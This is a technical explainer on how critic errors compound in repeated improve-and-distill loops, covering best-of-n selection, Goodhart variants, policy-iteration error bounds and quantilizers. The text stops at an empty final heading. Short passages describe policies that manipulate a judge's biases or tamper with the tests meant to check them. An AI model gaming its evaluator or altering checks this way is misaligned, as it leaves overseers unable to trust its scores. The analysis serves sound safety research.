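# Critic Error and Overoptimization Across Repeated Rounds of Policy Improvement and Distillation

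## How improve-and-distill loops work and what a critic error is

An improve-and-distill loop trains a machine-learning system on improved versions of its own behaviour. The system first learns to imitate a demonstrator, usually a person. A second learned system scores the imitator's behaviour, and a selection or search procedure uses those scores to find behaviour better than the imitator usually produces. The imitator then learns to produce that better behaviour directly, and the cycle repeats. Researchers have built game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models this way.

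The critic learned from a limited set of examples, so some of its scores are wrong. A procedure that looks for high scores will select those that are too high more often than random selection would, and the next round builds on whatever it selected. Developers can retrain the critic between rounds, which might limit the errors or make them grow faster.

### One round in a question-answering assistant

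Suppose a company wants an assistant for household questions. It pays people to write good answers to thousands of questions, such as "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?", and trains a language model to imitate them. The trained model is a policy, the general term for anything that chooses actions or writes responses. Formally, a policy is a probability distribution over possible responses to a question, so the same question can get many different answers, some more likely than others. This first version, trained only by imitation, is the base policy.

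Next the company shows raters pairs of the assistant's answers, asks which is better, and trains a second model, the critic, to predict their choices. The term "critic" covers any learned function that scores behaviour and then becomes the target of optimization. Language-model researchers usually call theirs a reward model, while games and robotics researchers more often use a value function, which estimates how well things will go from a given position.

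For each question, the policy writes ten answers, the critic scores them, and the company keeps the highest-scoring one. This improvement step is best-of-n sampling with n = 10. In the distillation step, the company trains the policy on the selected answers until it writes similar ones on the first attempt. The two steps make one round. Without distillation, the company would have to generate ten answers for every one it served. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) designed *BOND* to avoid this extra computation.

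Sessa and colleagues also derived how best-of-n selection changes the probability of an answer. Where ties are negligible, it multiplies that probability by n × p^(n−1), where p is the share of the policy's answers that score lower. With n = 10, the top-scoring answers become ten times as likely, and a median-scoring one becomes about fifty times less likely. A critic error is any difference between an answer's score and its true worth, but because the formula depends only on how answers rank, only errors that change the ranking do damage under selection. A critic that adds three points to every score picks the same winners as an accurate one.

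### Repeating the round

In reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from reward, this kind of loop has long been called policy iteration. The exact form computes the value of every action under the current policy, switches to a policy that takes the highest-valued action in each state, and repeats. Approximate policy iteration, which *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) surveys, uses learned estimates instead of exact values. *Approximate Modified Policy Iteration* (2012) includes a counterpart to distillation, a variant that finds the next policy by training a classifier to predict the best action. However, *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (2025) points out that treating the policy update as supervised learning gives up any guarantee about a single iteration.

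The version closest to the household assistant is Expert Iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) tried on the board game Hex in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. A neural network, the apprentice, plays against itself to produce positions. In each position, a tree search, the expert, looks ahead and finds a stronger move. A new apprentice learns to imitate those moves and then guides the next search, which makes the expert stronger. The pace of improvement depends on how far the expert is ahead of the apprentice and how much of that lead the new apprentice copies. In the Hex runs, late apprentices playing without search comfortably beat experts from earlier in training. AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero use the same loop. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) classes Expert Iteration as approximate policy iteration, with a search several moves deep in place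 of the textbook step that looks one action ahead.

The Hex example does not exactly match the assistant. The value of a Hex move depends on how well the player continues, so a value function that was exactly right for last week's policy can be wrong for this week's, even in positions it has seen thousands of times. A finished answer is a single action with nothing after it, so its value does not depend on which policy wrote it. The assistant's critic becomes inaccurate for a simpler reason, because the answers it scores stop resembling the ones it learned from.

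The usual measure of how far a new policy has moved from the base policy is KL divergence. It is the average, over answers sampled from the new policy, of the logarithm of how much likelier each answer is under the new policy than under the base policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical and has no upper limit. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the square root of KL, written d, because KL behaves like a squared distance. For best-of-n, KL is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.40 nats for n = 10.

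KL is a poor measure for comparing different methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n to get the same improvement, and a policy can drift far in ways unrelated to the score. KL also changes when the two distributions are swapped, which matters for distillation. Plain training on the selected outputs minimizes the version that pushes the policy to cover everything the selection might have picked, while the reverse version concentrates the policy on the outputs most likely to be picked. Sessa and colleagues mix the two. In their summarization tests, the reward model ranked the policy's outputs lower when they used the covering version alone.

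Repeating the loop compounds the selection. Sessa and colleagues observe that taking the best of ten answers from a policy that already writes best-of-ten answers is the same as taking the best of a hundred from the original policy, provided the distillation was exact and the critic has not changed. A third round makes it the best of a thousand, so the typical answer is now one that the base policy wrote once in a thousand attempts.

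Stopping after one round avoids most of this. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, describe the loop as running for K rounds and treat K = 1 as a method in its own right. With K = 1, the critic only has to estimate the value of the demonstrator's behaviour, using data the demonstrator produced. From the second round on, it has to evaluate a policy whose behaviour was never recorded.

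Even with K = 1, it takes a constraint on the improvement step to keep the policy near the demonstrator, such as allowing only actions that the base policy proposed. Without a constraint, a single round can move the policy to the highest-scoring action anywhere, however strange. *Generative Value Classifier* (2026) compares best-of-n, which considers only actions drawn from a model of the recorded behaviour, with an actor network that follows the critic's gradient toward higher scores. On one puzzle task, the actor peaked at about 30% success and then declined, while best-of-n kept improving to 40%. On another task, the actor learned more slowly but caught up at 96%, so following the gradient risks a decline but does not always cause one.

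### Why selection favours errors

Suppose a critic scores ten actions that are each worth exactly 0, and its errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The critic is unbiased, since its expected error is 0 for any action chosen in advance. But the improvement step picks the action with the highest score, and the largest of ten such draws averages about 1.54. The score therefore rises by about 1.54 on average, with no true gain.

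*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the effect for business decisions, where an analyst ranks projects by estimated value and is then disappointed by the one chosen. Its example, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, has three alternatives and an expected disappointment of 0.85. Reinforcement-learning researchers call the effect overestimation. The chosen action's score exceeds its true value because the action was chosen for its score, and the gap grows with more candidates.

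Real actions differ in value, so selection does some good. If the true values also vary with standard deviation 1, the scores spread more widely, and the best of ten has an expected score of 2.18. Gao and colleagues show that when the true values and the noise are both normal, the true share of this score equals the variance of the true values divided by the total variance, which here is one half. The company therefore gets a real improvement of 1.09, and the other 1.09 is critic error. A perfect critic would have delivered an improvement of 1.54. Noise like this reduces the expected improvement but never makes it negative.

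The next example continues the loop with all true values back at 0. If there are only ten actions, a frozen critic (one that nobody retrains) picks the same action again and the policy stops changing. But an assistant has a practically unlimited number of possible answers, so the second round samples ten new ones from a policy that already favors overrated answers. The table shows the distilled policy's average score over three rounds, assuming exact distillation and independent errors across answers. In the last column, each round replaces the frozen critic with one that is equally noisy but makes new, unrelated errors.

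| Round | Frozen critic: equivalent n from the base policy | Frozen critic: KL from the base policy (nats) | Frozen critic: average score | New independent errors each round: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 2 | 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 1.54 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 1.54 |

Under the frozen critic, the overestimation keeps growing, though by less each round. Under the replaced critic, it starts from zero every round because the new errors are unrelated to the answers that the old errors favoured. If each refit also made the critic more accurate, the overestimation would fall. For example, halving the noise in the second round lowers it to 0.77. A refit that only trained the critic to reproduce its old scores would give exactly the results in the frozen column.

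This calculation describes an idealized critic and optimistically assumes that its errors are independent. A neural network's errors are correlated across similar answers. If the critic overrates one long answer about wine stains, it probably overrates long answers in general, and the policy can shift steadily toward longer answers instead of relying on chance to produce answers the critic overrates.

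### Where the errors come from

Some of a critic's error is noise. Raters get tired or disagree, and the company could pay for only a limited number of comparisons, so another batch of the same size would have produced different mistakes. Averaging over more labels reduces this noise.

Distribution shift is the difference between the behaviour the critic was trained on and the behaviour it now scores. The critic learned from raters' comparisons of the base policy's answers. Three rounds later, the policy writes kinds of answers the raters never saw, so the critic has to extrapolate. Labels on these new answers help with this, but more labels on the old ones barely do.

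A label source that is systematically wrong is harder to deal with. If raters reliably prefer a confident tone to a correct answer, the critic will only learn that preference more precisely from a million more comparisons. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) find a version of this problem under every common kind of supervision. Human raters favor authoritative phrasing and tidy formatting. AI judges pass along their own blind spots. Automatic checkers, such as unit tests or answer keys, give full marks to lucky guesses with invented reasoning.

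Much of the experimental evidence on critic errors comes from setups that cannot detect this last kind. Because human labels are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human labelers and trained smaller critics on its labels. The large model's score is the gold score, which the experiment treats as the truth, and the score from the critic being optimized is the proxy score. This makes it easy to see when the two scores diverge. It also makes the label source correct by definition, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work.

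Outside machine learning, this subject is known as Goodhart's law, usually stated as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways this happens in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

The ten-action example illustrates regressional Goodhart, in which selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its noise. Only a perfect measure avoids this entirely. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where further optimization is useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the error distribution. The danger comes from long-tailed errors, where enormous overestimates are rare but not vanishingly rare.

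Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes into a region where the usual relationship between the critic's score and true quality no longer holds. Either the critic learned too simple a rule from a narrow range of cases, or the world works differently in that region. Gao and colleagues give the example of a critic that learns that longer answers are always better because longer answers were better among those the raters saw. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and adds that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimization increases. Gao and colleagues attribute the rise and subsequent fall of gold scores in their experiments mainly to extremal Goodhart.

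Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure without changing what made it informative. For example, good answers about stains may be long because they contain more steps, but an assistant that learns to pad its answers makes them longer without adding steps. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term only for interventions, not for selection among existing cases. Distillation arguably counts as an intervention because it changes how the answers are produced.

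Adversarial Goodhart occurs when a second agent with its own goals exploits the measure. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see it in 2022, because they judged their models too weak for such a strategy. Four years later, Wang and colleagues classified policies that manipulate a judge's biases separately from policies that tamper with the tests meant to check them.

### Five ways to treat the critic between rounds

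The company's simplest option is to freeze the critic, as Sessa and colleagues do with their reward model. The critic then gets no new information, and all three sources of error remain as the policy changes.

The loop can also refit the critic on the data it already has. This would achieve little for a reward model, but it is natural for a value function, because the quantity to estimate changes with every new policy even when the dataset does not. The risk is what Brandfonbrener and colleagues call iterative error exploitation, in which reusing the same data lets errors persist and grow across rounds.

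A third possibility is to let the critic produce its own training labels, or to have one model both write and grade the answers. These labels are easy to produce in unlimited numbers. But Wang and colleagues' concern about co-adaptation applies most directly here, because the policy and evaluator can adjust to each other and come to share blind spots.

Fresh outside labels cost more. The company sends the current policy's answers to raters, or to another source that neither the policy nor the critic influences, and retrains the critic on the resulting labels. Gao and colleagues recommend this over keeping the critic static. It addresses both noise and distribution shift, but does not correct raters' consistent errors.

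Finally, the critic can learn from measured outcomes, such as whether the game was won or the stain came out. Anthony and colleagues trained their value network on the results of Hex games. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) describes a more recent loop for control policies. A simulator plays out the first 20 timesteps of each of 100 candidate actions, and the value network estimates only what comes after, so its errors can distort the ranking only through that estimate. The policy and value networks then train further on the results from 1,000 new problem instances.

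Refitting the value function can improve performance as well as limit the harm from critic error. In *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions* (2026), which uses an improve-and-distill loop in robotics, the success rate of the policy on its own rose from 13.3% to 20.0% after one distillation and to 46.7% after a second. Swapping in the newer value function while keeping the once-distilled policy fixed raised guided success from 40.0% to 66.7%, a gain about as large as that from the second distillation.

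In each of these regimes, the quantity to measure is the gap between proxy score and gold score after every round, with that round's critic supplying the proxy score. A reward model's scale has no natural zero, so the scores first need a common one; Gao and colleagues shift each score so that the base policy averages 0. Overoptimization means that the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score stalls or falls, so a growing gap alone does not show it. In the example with real differences between actions, a second round under the frozen critic widens the gap from 1.09 to 1.77, but the true gain rises by the same amount.

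## What the error bounds for repeated greedy improvement say

A loop that repeatedly improves a policy using a flawed critic can fall short of the best possible policy. Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis gave the classical bound on this gap in their 1996 book on neuro-dynamic programming, an older name for reinforcement learning with learned approximations. Their bound covers tasks with many steps, such as a board game or a robot's route.

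The usual way to add up rewards over many steps is to multiply a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count less. If the reward at every step is between 0 and 1, the most a policy can collect is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), which is also roughly the number of steps that matter. With γ = 0.9, this maximum is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

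The bound has two error terms. The critic error ε is the largest mistake the value function makes, in any state, about the value of the current policy. The second term, δ, covers the improvement and distillation steps. If the critic's scores favour one move and the distilled policy plays another, δ is the most this can cost in any state, by the critic's own scores. The loss of a policy is the gap between its value and that of the best policy, again in the worst state. In the long run, the loss is at most

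(δ + 2γε) / (1−γ)².

### Why the horizon counts twice

The first factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from adding up errors over the steps of the task. To choose between two moves, the improvement step adds each move's immediate reward to γ times the critic's value for the next position. The critic may overrate the position after the worse move by ε and underrate the one after the better move by ε, so the chosen move can be worse by as much as 2γε. Imperfect distillation can increase this loss by at most δ. The new policy can repeat the loss at every step, so one round can make it worse than its predecessor by at most the discounted total, (δ + 2γε)/(1−γ).

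An error that is the same for every available move does no harm, as in best-of-n selection. *StaQ* (Davey, Shilova and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this step in which each move's error is weighted by how much the new policy changed that move's probability, so a constant error cancels out.

The second factor comes from the rounds. With a perfect critic, each round would cut the loss to at most γ times its previous size. A flawed critic adds something back:

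new loss ≤ γ × old loss + (δ + 2γε)/(1−γ).

The error that one round adds then shrinks by a factor of γ in every later round. Summing the errors from all past rounds brings in the series 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) a second time, which is why this factor is squared in the bound.

When γ = 0.9 and δ = 0, the bound limits the eventual loss to 1.8 out of a possible 10 if the critic is accurate to within 0.01. With ε = 0.1 the limit is 18, but no policy can lose more than 10. The bound becomes useless once ε passes about 0.056, roughly half a percent of the range of values. It is much looser for longer horizons. At γ = 0.99 values can reach 100, and an error of 0.01 already gives a limit of 198.

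According to *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, experiments suggest that such bounds are often conservative, with most of the eventual improvement coming in the first few iterations. But Scherrer and Lesner (2012) argue in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* that the worst-case guarantee is tight for δ = 0, so no smaller limit holds for every task. Lazić, Hao and colleagues (2021), in *Optimization Issues in KL-Constrained Approximate Policy Iteration*, also describe plain approximate policy iteration as tending to perform poorly and often oscillating.

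The bound has a second factor of 1/(1−γ) because the policies may oscillate instead of converging. *Performance Bounds for Lambda Policy Iteration* (2007) shows that if ordinary policy iteration settles on a single policy, only one factor remains, which lowers the limit in the example from 1.8 to 0.18. Scherrer and Lesner remove the same factor without requiring convergence, by keeping the old policies and switching between them as the task proceeds. *Tight Performance Bounds for Approximate Modified Policy Iteration with Non-Stationary Policies* (2013) also covers keeping only some of the old policies, and its formula gives about 0.28 for a policy that cycles through the last ten. An improve-and-distill loop that keeps only its latest network has the weaker guarantee, with both factors, unless it converges.

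### What has to grow for errors to compound

The classical bound does not depend on the number of rounds. If ε stays at 0.01, the limit is 1.8 after a hundred rounds and after a million. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011) explains why by tracking the accumulated critic error as a running sum, in which each round adds its own error to γ times the sum so far. At γ = 0.9, an error from ten rounds ago counts for about 35% of its original size, and the sum can never exceed ten times the largest single error. The bound in *Performance Bounds for Policy-Based Average Reward Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) also levels off with more rounds, even though it has no discount factor and measures reward per step over the long run.

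A loop with a fixed ε can still make a policy worse. If the base policy starts with a loss of 1, the inequality allows its loss to rise towards 1.8. That limit keeps rising only if ε grows. The table applies the inequality to a policy that starts with the maximum loss of 10. In one column the critic error stays at 0.01, and in the other it grows by 10% per round as the policy moves away from the critic's training data.

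| Rounds completed | Largest possible loss, ε fixed at 0.01 | Largest possible loss, ε growing 10% per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| 12 | 4.1 | 5.4 |
| 25 | 2.4 | 10.4 |

If the critic's error grows over the rounds, the upper bound on the loss falls for twelve rounds, because the early rounds remove more of the original loss than they add. The bound then rises, and by round 25, when the critic is off by about 0.1, it has exceeded the largest possible loss. An actual loop may do much better than these bounds, but their fall and rise mirrors the rise and fall of gold scores that Gao and colleagues observed under overoptimization.

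For the household assistant, nothing follows a finished answer, so both horizon factors equal 1. If the critic scores every possible answer to within ε, the top-scoring answer is at most 2ε worse than the best one, in any round. Overestimation could keep growing in the earlier frozen-critic example because its normally distributed errors have no maximum, so no finite ε covers every possible answer.

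### From the largest error to the average error

The classical bound therefore depends on ε, which developers cannot measure and do not train the critic to reduce. Training reduces the critic's average error over the training data, but a critic with a tiny average error can still be badly wrong in a few states, and those states determine ε.

Rémi Munos derived bounds that use the average error instead. The average is taken over the states in the training data, but the policy may visit those states in different proportions or visit others, so the bounds include a concentrability coefficient to account for the mismatch. In its simplest form, this is the smallest number C such that no move from any state leads to any next state with probability more than C times that next state's share of the data. If some move can lead to a state that the data omit, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

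*Performance Bounds for Lambda Policy Iteration* gives bounds of this type, but with C^(1/p) times an average error in place of the largest error. The factor is C for the mean absolute error (p = 1) but only the square root of C for the root-mean-square error (p = 2), because that average already gives large errors more weight.

Suppose a value function is exact everywhere except in one kind of position, where it is too high by 5, and that these positions make up 0.1% of the data. Its average error is 0.005, which would look excellent in a validation report. The improvement step then favours these positions because their scores are high, and the next policy spends half its time in them. Although the value function hasn't changed, its average error on the new policy's behaviour is 2.5, which is 500 times larger.

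With best-of-n selection, the corresponding factor is n. Best-of-ten makes no answer more than ten times as likely as before, so the critic's average absolute error on the distilled policy's answers can be at most ten times its average on the base policy's answers. Each further round against the same critic multiplies that limit by ten, so an average error of 0.01 could in principle become 0.1, then 1, then 10. The error reaches these limits only if it is confined to the top-scoring answers.

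In these terms, refitting the critic helps by changing the distribution on which its average error is small. Retraining on labelled answers from the current policy moves that distribution along with the policy, so the next round starts again from a factor of ten. Retraining on the original comparisons leaves the distribution unchanged, so the factor keeps multiplying however often the critic is refit. The later experiments on fresh labels and reused data test these two predictions. The theory doesn't guarantee that a critic trained on fresh labels will have as small an average error on the new data as the old critic had on the old data. For example, raters may find the later answers harder to judge.

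### Averaging out the errors of past rounds

All the bounds so far add up the sizes of the errors and ignore their signs. If the critic overrates a move in one round and underrates it in the next, the bounds count the two errors as much as two overestimates of the same sizes. This is reasonable for a purely greedy loop, because each new policy depends only on the latest critic, so an earlier critic's error can't offset the latest one.

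*Leverage the Average* (Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues, 2020) showed that adding a common penalty to the improvement step changes this. The step then maximizes the critic's score minus λ times the KL divergence from the previous round's policy. The solution multiplies the previous policy's probability for each action by exp(q/λ), where q is the action's score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Since every round applies the same formula, starting from a uniform policy, the policy after k rounds is proportional to exp((q₁ + q₂ + … + q_k)/λ). It therefore ranks actions by the sum of their scores from all the critics so far, or equivalently by their average.

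Kitamura, Zhu and Matsubara (2021), in *Geometric Value Iteration*, restate the resulting theorem. After k rounds, the loss is at most

2/(1−γ) × [ largest entry of |(ε₁ + … + ε_k)/k| + (2q_max + λγ ln A)/k ].

Each ε is a signed table of errors with an entry for every state and action, q_max is the largest value that any critic assigned, and A is the number of actions. The bound averages the errors before taking the largest entry, so errors of opposite sign cancel. It also has only one factor of 1/(1−γ) in front. Vieillard and colleagues describe their bound as the first to combine these two advantages.

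How much averaging helps depends on how correlated the errors are across rounds. Suppose each round's error at a given state and action has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. If the errors are independent, their average over k rounds has standard deviation 0.01/√k, which is 0.001 after a hundred rounds. If every round repeats the same error, averaging does not reduce it.

Real loops fall somewhere between these two cases. If half the variance comes from a component that never changes, perhaps a bias in a dataset that every refit uses, the average levels off at about 0.007 however long the loop runs. Correlation that fades over rounds does less harm. If each round's error has a correlation of 0.9 with the last one's, 0.81 with the one before that, and so on, the average still shrinks towards zero, but slowly, reaching about 0.004 after a hundred rounds.

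Averaging therefore reduces the noise in a critic but not its consistent mistakes, such as those it learns from biased raters.

The drawback is the second term in the brackets. With γ = 0.9 and q_max = 10, the part without λ is 400/k, so the bound is useless before round 40 and still allows a loss of 4 at round 100. The classical bound's dependence on the starting policy shrinks much faster, as 0.9^k. The theorem gives no guarantee for a robot or language model that goes through two or three rounds of distillation, although the averaging itself starts in the second round.

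A penalty on divergence from the base policy limits distribution shift by keeping the new policy near the data, but it does not average critics across rounds. The new policy is proportional to the base policy times exp(q_k/λ), where q_k is the latest critic, and no earlier critic appears in the formula.

Replacing the penalty with a hard limit on KL also removes the averaging. Lazić and colleagues showed this with a choice between two actions with noisy rewards, using 20 trials per round to estimate the gap between their rewards. Under a penalty, the policy moves in proportion to the estimated gap, so a small estimate in the wrong direction causes a small wrong move that later rounds undo. Under a hard limit, the policy moves as far as the limit allows towards whichever action looks better, even if the estimated gap is tiny. By their formula, the chance of moving in the wrong direction is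 at least 13% per round when the true gap is half the standard deviation of the noise, and at least 1.3% when the gap equals the standard deviation. Over 100 rounds, the penalized version converged on the better action in every problem they tried, while the version with the hard limit found that action quickly but kept switching away from it.

Cancellation can also fail when the errors are rare and large. Kitamura and colleagues ran the penalized loop in small mazes with an error drawn from between 0 and 100 once every 100 rounds and no error in the other rounds. With a light penalty, the policy oscillated and never converged. With a heavy one, it found the best route but much more slowly. They propose a penalty that rises when the critic's error is large. Because that error is unknown in practice, their algorithm uses the largest mismatch between the critic's predictions and its training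 targets instead. This mismatch is a sensible substitute on recorded data, but it cannot detect errors about behaviour that the data omit.

### The cancellation test with neural networks

The theorem is hard to apply to a working loop for two reasons. First, the original proof covers value iteration, which is related to policy iteration but updates the value estimate by one step per round instead of evaluating each policy in full. Davey and colleagues extended the averaging result to a version of policy iteration that also rewards the policy for staying random. Second, the exact policy needs the scores of every past critic, which takes too much memory. Distilling the sum of those scores into a single network solves this but brings back the error term δ, which contributes its own loss even when the critic is perfect.

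The StaQ algorithm skips distillation. It stores the last M critics, deletes the oldest when a new one arrives, and computes the policy directly from a weighted sum of their scores. The extra error from deleting old critics provably shrinks exponentially as M grows.

Davey and colleagues themselves doubted that real networks make errors that cancel. Deep reinforcement learning usually trains each new critic starting from the previous critic's weights, and successive training sets overlap because they come from the same store of recent experience. Both practices correlate the errors of neighbouring rounds, so it is unclear in advance whether averaging will help.

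Whether errors from different rounds cancel was tested on small discretized versions of two standard control problems, swinging up a pendulum and driving an underpowered car out of a valley, because their true values can be computed. A neural network learned the values, with 5,000 gradient steps per round, while the policy update was exact. After every round, the network's true error was computed for each action in each state, and the largest entry of the weighted average of the last M errors was compared with the largest entry of the latest error. The two would be equal if the errors were identical across rounds. Over 50 runs, the averaged error fell below the latest one as the rounds went on, so at least some cancellation occurred.

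The result supports the mechanism but does not establish the 1/√k rate. Under the test's settings, the weights on older critics decay by about 3% per round, so even independent errors would level off at about 12% of their original size, the same reduction as averaging about 68 rounds. The comparison also shows only that the averaged error was smaller than the latest error, and the tasks are far smaller than anything a language model does. The test did not include a distillation step, and distillation errors do not average out in the theorem.

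Results on five simplified Atari games support the same conclusion. With M = 1, which removes the averaging, training was sometimes unstable and performance could collapse. Scores improved almost steadily with more stored critics, and M = 300 was virtually indistinguishable from keeping every critic. On one of the games, using 300 critics instead of one only increased the running time from 9.6 to 10.5 hours. The games have no exact values to compare the critics against, so some of the improvement could come from smaller policy changes between rounds, which the same penalty also produces. In all of these runs the policy kept collecting new experience, so each critic learned from at least some data that its predecessor had not seen. A loop that refits on one fixed dataset lacks that source of variation.

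## Repeated best-of-n selection against a frozen critic

A frozen critic makes the same errors in every round, so they never cancel. This consistency also means that simple arithmetic gives the combined effect of any number of best-of-n rounds. Suppose the company with the household assistant runs four rounds of best-of-16.

### Four rounds of best-of-16

For any answer y, let F be the share of the base policy's answers that the critic ranks no higher than y. The best of 16 samples ranks no higher than y only if all 16 do, which happens with probability F^16. If distillation is exact, a single sample from the new policy has the same distribution as the best of 16 from the base policy. The second round draws 16 samples from the new policy, and all of them rank no higher than y with probability (F^16)^16 = F^256. Two rounds are therefore equivalent to one best-of-256 selection from the base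 policy. In general, k rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to one round of best-of-n^k.

| Rounds completed | Equivalent n from the base policy | KL from the base policy (nats) | Samples drawn per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1.84 | 16 |
| 2 | 256 | 4.55 | 32 |
| 3 | 4,096 | 7.32 | 48 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 10.09 | 64 |

Four rounds of best-of-16 selection require only 64 answers per training question, but they can select as strongly as a single round of best-of-65,536, which would be impractical to run. This is possible because each round builds on the answers selected in the previous one.

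Sessa and colleagues built an iterative version of BOND on this identity. Sampling with a large N takes a lot of compute and eventually causes overoptimization, so their method fixes a small n, such as 2, and repeats. This removes the need to choose N in advance, but the number of rounds now determines it, and sixteen rounds of best-of-2 also equal best-of-65,536.

They also show that best-of-N exactly maximizes a familiar objective, a reward minus a KL penalty, where the reward depends only on how an answer ranks and the penalty has weight 1/(N−1). One round of best-of-16 therefore corresponds to a weight of 1/15, and four rounds to 1/65,535. The implied penalty becomes more than 4,000 times weaker even though nobody has changed a setting.

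A summarization test against one fixed reward model compared iterative runs using n = 2 and n = 4 with ordinary runs aimed at N = 4, 8 or 16. The ordinary runs levelled off, starting with the smallest N, while the iterative runs kept gaining. Both kinds had essentially the same trade-off between score and KL, as the identity implies. Because every score came from the reward model being optimized against, the test confirms the compounding but cannot show when true quality stops improving.

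Google DeepMind fine-tuned several of its open Gemma models with J-BOND, a refined version of BOND. The policy continually distils the best of two samples drawn from a moving average of its own past versions, rather than training in separate rounds. In the Gemma tests, its KL from the base policy rose linearly with training. *Faster WIND* aims to speed up this kind of iterative distillation.

More rounds would do no harm if the critic ranked every answer correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that such a critic is optimal for best-of-N at every N and for any starting policy, so it is optimal in every round. In reinforcement learning, however, the paper shows that a perfectly accurate reward model can produce a worse policy than a less accurate one.

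*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes an alternative to repeating the round, which is to keep best-of-N with a fixed N when serving users and train the policy to supply good candidates for it. The training reward can come from the environment instead of the critic, which makes this approach less sensitive to critic errors. But it brings back the extra compute at serving time that distillation was meant to remove.

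### How likely a rare failure can become

Suppose the base policy has a one-in-a-million chance of telling someone to mix bleach with ammonia. Best-of-n can select this advice only if at least one of the n samples contains it, and the probability of that is at most n times the probability that a single sample does. After k rounds, an event with probability p under the base policy therefore has probability at most n^k × p.

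With n = 16, the upper bound on the probability of the bleach advice is 16 in a million after one round, 256 in a million after two, 0.41% after three, and 6.6% after four. After five rounds it exceeds 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything. The bound is close to the actual probability if the critic ranks the bleach advice above everything else, which would be 6.3% after four rounds and 65% after five.

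The bound holds for any critic, even one designed by an adversary. But it describes a worst case, and a failure that the critic ranks below most other answers would quickly disappear. If the company can accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of the bleach advice, the bound allows at most two rounds.

Using the bound requires an estimate of p, which is hard to get for rare failures. The company would need about three million samples from the base policy, with no failure among them, to be 95% confident that p is below one in a million. The bound also assumes exact distillation, but a network trained on the selected answers may generalize from them and produce dangerous advice more often than the selection procedure would.

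Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a design with the same kind of guarantee in *Quantilizers: A safer alternative to maximizers for limited optimization*. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), illustrates the problem with maximizers using an AI system told to win money on the stock market. A system that maximizes expected winnings would do so even if it caused a crash. *When to use quantilization* defines a q-quantilizer as an agent that sorts the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so a quantilizer with q = 1/16 has the same cap as best-of-16.

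Under that cap, the quantilizer achieves a higher average critic score than best-of-n. If the critic's scores follow a standard normal distribution, the top sixteenth of answers averages 1.97, while the best of 16 samples averages 1.77. Best-of-16 sometimes returns a mediocre answer because all 16 samples have mediocre scores, while the quantilizer draws only from the top sixteenth. *Explained simply quantilizers* points out that designers can choose what fraction to draw from based on their tolerance for risk.

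Repetition weakens the quantilizer's guarantee just as fast, since the top sixteenth of the top sixteenth is the top 256th. It also undermines the reason for trusting the base distribution. According to *When to use quantilization*, a teacher may forget to include some failures in the reward function, but should remember to include the mistakes they often make themselves. That argument applies to behaviour copied from people, but after one round of distillation, the critic's preferences have already shaped the base distribution for the next round, and a mistake that no person would make may have become common in it.

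A similar multiplication can occur within one round when a task involves many decisions. If a system quantilizes each decision separately with a cap of 16, a failure that requires three unusual decisions in a row can become 16³, or 4,096, times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to such tasks and gives an efficient algorithm for computing the policy.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a similar concern in 2016 about loops that combine many copies of a weak agent into a stronger one and then distil the result. If a task needs ten decisions, each wrong 1% of the time, and any mistake ruins the outcome, the combination fails 9.6% of the time. A few rounds could bring the failure rate close to 1 even if it began extremely small. Best-of-n is less vulnerable, because a bad sample does damage only if the critic ranks it first. In the worst case,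 though, its failure rate also grows each round by a factor close to the number of samples.

Christiano's proposed remedy, reliability amplification, has several copies propose actions and then vote on them. If three copies each fail independently with probability ε, the probability that at least two fail is about 3ε². If each round multiplied the failure rate by 16 and then applied this vote, the rate would shrink over time, provided it started below about 0.13%. This is the best case, in which two sound copies always agree on a good action. If the copies all relied on a frozen critic's scores, they would not fail independently, because they would all overrate the same answers.

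### The curves that Gao and colleagues measured

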